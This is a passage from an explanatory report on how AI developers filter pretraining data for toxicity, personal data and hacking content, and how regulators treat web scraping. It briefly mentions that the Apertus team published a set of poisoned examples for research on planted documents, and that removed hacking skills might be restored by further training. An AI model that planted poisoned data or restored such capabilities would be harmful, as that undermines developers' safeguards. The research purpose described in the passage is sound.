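| Llama 2 (2023) | Sites with a lot of personal data | About 0.2% of English documents in the corpus rated toxic |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Sites with a lot of personal data, adult sites, sites rated harmful | Tests of verbatim memorization in the finished models |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Text flagged by a weapons filter, about half of several biology datasets | No substantial difference in biology from a similar model without the cut |
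| JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026) | Malicious sites, personal data, text flagged by a classifier for sensitive content | No figures for these filters |
| Beam (2026) | Duplicates, sexual content, sensitive personal data | No figures for these filters |
| Apertus (2025) | Sites that opted out, three kinds of personal data, the most toxic 5% of some web text | Share of text lost to opt-outs, tests of verbatim memorization |

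Most of the results in the last column concern the finished corpus or model, and none is an error rate for a safety or privacy filter.

### Careful measurements of other filters

Developers do measure error rates when a filter affects the quality of a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5% for the filter that removes blank pages from scanned documents, and 89.5% and 92.0% for a filter that catches text that repeats in a loop. It reports that each filter wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. It also reports that Reflection's English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after rules on form, and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier.

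The same report describes safety filtering in one paragraph, without numbers. It states how often Reflection's software mistakes a good page for a blank one, but not how often the software misses a home address. JD.com's paper likewise specifies the length of the word runs, the number of hashes and the similarity threshold used in deduplication, but gives no removal rate for personal data.

Reflection says its future filtering will include detection for specific harms, which suggests Beam's corpus had no separate filter for subjects such as biological weapons. In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those scores are weak evidence about the pretraining filters, because the model also learned when to refuse during post-training.

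### Filtering choices that pass to other developers

A developer who reuses a public dataset also takes over its creator's filtering. Motif Technologies took about 70% of its corpus from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets and used every component NVIDIA had released. *Motif 3* reports that the company applied "additional filtering" to some components, but its description of the data does not specify which ones or what the company removed.

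A later developer can delete more from such a dataset but cannot easily restore what is missing. Motif's engineers could remove a page with a patient's name and diagnosis if NVIDIA's filters let it through and the engineers looked for it. But if the filters wrongly deleted a clear explanation of drug overdoses, the engineers might never notice, and they would have to go back to the original crawl to recover it.

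Corrections don't pass on automatically either, as with the abuse images in older copies of LAION-5B.

### Apertus

Apertus has the fullest public account of filtering at 15 trillion tokens. Researchers at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text in 1,811 languages. They started from public datasets such as FineWeb and added several steps of their own. They published the data-preparation scripts and toxicity classifiers along with the models, so outsiders can test the filters.

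Website owners can opt out of crawling by publishing a robots.txt file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version that was in force when the crawler visited. Many owners added rules against AI crawlers only recently, so older crawls still contain their pages.

The Apertus team applied robots.txt rules retroactively. It ranked sites by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb2, then downloaded the robots.txt files of the top million English and top million non-English sites in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers from certain content by then, the team removed that content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. *Apertus* estimates that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

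The team kept the text of any site whose file was unavailable, so an owner who has taken a site offline has less protection than one who keeps it running and blocks crawlers. Only site owners can opt out through these files, even when their pages mention other people. The Ohio woman's brother, for example, would have had to rely on the blogging service that hosted her post to opt out.

The team masked email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in web text, but not in code or mathematics, where false matches are common. The protection of personal data in code therefore depends on what the creators of the original datasets had removed.

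**Toxicity.** The classifiers that picked out the most toxic 5% of documents were trained mostly on the *Toxicity of the Commons* collection of historical newspapers and books. The labels covered violence and abuse, and bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Because most of the training text is old, the classifiers may be poor at recognising modern slang. They are also unlikely to flag an article that recommends starvation, since the labels don't cover that kind of harm.

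The filter also covered less of the corpus than the 5% figure suggests. The team exempted code, mathematics, FineWeb-Edu and a similar educational subset of DCLM, on the grounds that the selection of such text had already filtered it. The larger model's training schedule shows how much this matters:

| Part of the run (trillions of tokens) | Main source of English web text | Toxicity filter applied? |
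|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | FineWeb-Edu, lenient version | No |
| 5 to 12 | High-quality part of FineWeb, plus FineWeb-Edu | Only to the first |
| 12 to 15 | Educational part of DCLM | No |

For 8 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens, all the English text from general web crawls came from exempt collections. FineWeb-Edu's results on misogynist forums suggest that an educational filter reduces some kinds of abuse, but it was not designed to detect toxicity. The lenient version also keeps about a third of FineWeb, so it is much less selective than the version that produced those results.

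### A training loss that leaves out tokens

The Apertus team also changed the training procedure to limit memorization. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict every token. With the "Goldfish" loss, it skips a few:

L = −(1 / |G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The model still uses a skipped token as context for later ones, but it never learns to predict that token at that point. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the token, and a wrong guess can make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

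The method uses a hash of the surrounding text (50 tokens in Apertus) to choose which tokens to skip, so exact copies of a passage have the same gaps. If the gaps differed between copies, the model would learn the whole passage after a few repetitions. Near-copies are a possible weakness, because one changed word can alter the hash and move the gap, and the model may then learn from one version what it skipped in another.

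Apertus skipped 2% of tokens, or about 0.3 trillion in the whole run. If the gaps fall independently, the chance that a passage of n tokens has none is 0.98ⁿ:

| Length of passage | Chance of no skipped token |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 90% |
| 50 tokens | 36% |
| 500 tokens | 0.004% |

The method should therefore protect a book chapter far better than a phone number. The brother's mobile number would have little protection in Apertus, because the masking step does not cover phone numbers, and a phone number is only about five tokens long, so it would usually contain no gap.

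To measure memorization, the team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, between 1 and 128 times each. They compared the models' continuations with the originals by the longest sequence of words in common and the longest unbroken match. They report that the method suppressed verbatim recall even after 128 exposures, with little effect on the models' other abilities, but the paper also includes case studies of failures.

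The Gutenberg passages resemble copyrighted books more than personal data, so the test provides little evidence about short private facts. Dilution among other training text may also explain part of the result. The larger model trained on one set of passages during its first 9 trillion tokens, so even passages with 128 copies appeared only about once every 70 billion tokens. In Hubble's larger corpus, the most repeated biographies appeared once every 2 billion tokens. Separating the effect of dilution from that of the modified loss at this scale would require training another large model on the same corpus with the ordinary loss.

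The team also added a small set of poisoned examples to the corpus and published them, so other researchers can use the released models to study planted documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has published a rare comparison of a large commercial model with and without a filter. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's most capable open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

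Moonshot removed hacking data from the training material before releasing the model's parameters, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data and 33% for the model's predecessor. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor.

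This result is probably not evidence about pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the model shares the base of its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in post-training. If that is right, Moonshot must have cut the data from later training, after the base model had already learned whatever Kimi K3's corpus contained about hacking. Someone with the parameters might then be able to restore the missing skills with modest further training.

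Maier describes Moonshot's announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report. Anyone can test the open-weight model, but checking the 9.5-point difference would also require the unfiltered build.

### Surveys of technical reports

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 papers on English language models for statements about removing harmful text. They sorted the methods into eight groups, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocklists of sites. Their table lists ten models whose reports mention no such method, among them GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At least two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are further-trained versions of other companies' models, so their developers had no pretraining corpus to describe.

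Four other models, including Gemini, rely on what the researchers call a safety policy. In its Gemini report, Google mentions safety filtering "to remove harmful content based on our policies" but does not explain what those policies cover. The researchers also put Llama 3 in this group because, they say, Meta detected toxic text without removing it. That description fits Llama 2 better, since Meta describes excluding whole sites in its Llama 3 paper. Some of the survey's classifications may therefore be wrong.

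Even when a report names its filter, readers may not know what the filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to English pages from an August 2024 crawl and counted the sentences about identifiable people that each one deleted. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
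|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

A developer could call any of the first three a toxicity filter, yet the word list removed 15 to 32 times as many sentences as Perspective. The researchers conclude that filtering affects women most. This holds for the word list and the fastText classifier, but the quality filter in the table removed more sentences about men.

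Islam and Zaman (2026) examined whether reporting improves from one model to the next in *What Carries Forward?*. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining, taken from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The questions cover where the data came from, how the developer processed it, what it contains and how much computation training took.

The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 14 releases whose developers also shared training code and data resources averaged 16.1, and the 27 that offered little beyond the model's parameters averaged 5.2. Of those 27, 14 explained the purpose of their data processing well enough to earn credit, ten described the methods, and only six described the techniques. Two gave an adequate breakdown by language.

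Newer models were often less well documented than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the documentation score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Developers stopped meeting a requirement in 38 cases and began meeting one in 28. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its series. Llama's fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8 with Llama 3.1, when Meta described its data processing in more detail. But Meta has not named its sources and given their proportions since the first Llama.

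A low score means the documentation was insufficient, not that the developer filtered badly. A chatbot scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every answer but did not score independently. The sample excludes models that companies offer only as a service, so the survey cannot show how much their developers disclose.

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open-weight one, to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

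Under the template, companies have to name the large public datasets they used and list the sites from which they scraped the most text. They also have to describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to report how well their filters worked or how much personal data remains. Motif's list of NVIDIA datasets already provides part of the required information.

The Ohio man could learn from a summary that a developer had scraped the service hosting his sister's blog, but not whether her post was in the corpus or had passed the filters.

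### Data-protection rules on web scraping

Privacy law goes further, covering what developers do with personal data as well as what they disclose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when private companies collect web text for training. The board adopted the guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so the final version may differ.

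The draft also covers companies that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped, so a company subject to the GDPR can't avoid responsibility by using a public corpus.

Before collection, the draft suggests that developers:

- consider whether synthetic data could replace personal data
- define precisely what they want to collect, and make an inventory of it
- use filters to exclude certain categories of data
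- skip sites that by their nature contain certain types of data, and sites that clearly oppose scraping.

After collection, the board suggests filters that recognise data by its format, which would include the regular expressions used for FineWeb and Apertus. Where feasible, developers could also replace real data with synthetic data, remove the link between data and a person, or replace the person's name with a code. To keep personal data accurate, the board recommends using reliable sources and recording when the data was collected.

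A developer also needs a legal basis for using personal data. Private companies often rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The company or someone else must have a lawful interest, such as building a useful chatbot. Using the personal data must be necessary for that purpose. The interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the company's interest, which lawyers call the balancing test.

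The test could give different results for two pages in the same crawl. The public needs to know how a minister voted but has no comparable need to know about a teacher's illness described on a family blog. Safeguards such as deleting personal data early, helping people exercise their rights, and limiting memorization count in the developer's favour. A developer who has never measured how much a filter misses will find it hard to show how much protection it provides.

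Comparing the draft with developers' accounts shows where current practice falls short:

| Measure in the draft guidelines | Developers' accounts |
|---|---|
| Skip sites that by their nature contain certain types of data | Meta excluded sites with a lot of personal data for Llama 2 and Llama 3 |
| Skip sites that oppose scraping | Apertus applied opt-outs to older crawls too |
| Recognise personal data by its format | Apertus masked three kinds; JD.com and Reflection report broader removal without error rates |
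| Use synthetic data instead of real data | JD.com used over 60% synthetic data in a late stage of training, but to improve reasoning |
| Exclude sensitive categories such as health | Reflection reports removing "sensitive" personal data without defining it |
| Limit memorization | Apertus changed the training loss; Reflection removed duplicates |

The largest gap concerns health data and other special categories of data, which a web crawl is certain to contain and which the GDPR in principle forbids companies to process without a specific exception. When a developer collects such data only incidentally, the EDPB considers that *GC and Others*, a ruling on search engines by the EU's highest court, may be relevant. The ruling ties an operator's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". To rely on it, a developer would have to take measures to prevent both the collection and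 the spread of the data, and the EDPB wants each case assessed separately.

Masking by format cannot find the mention of the brother's bipolar disorder. The best classifier that Minamoto and colleagues trained might find it, but with many false alarms. At the speed they estimated, searching 21 billion documents of similar length would take about 900 GPUs more than a month. That is a large expense, but Reflection used 6,144 GPUs to pretrain Beam, and a developer of that size could hardly argue that it is unable to run such a search.
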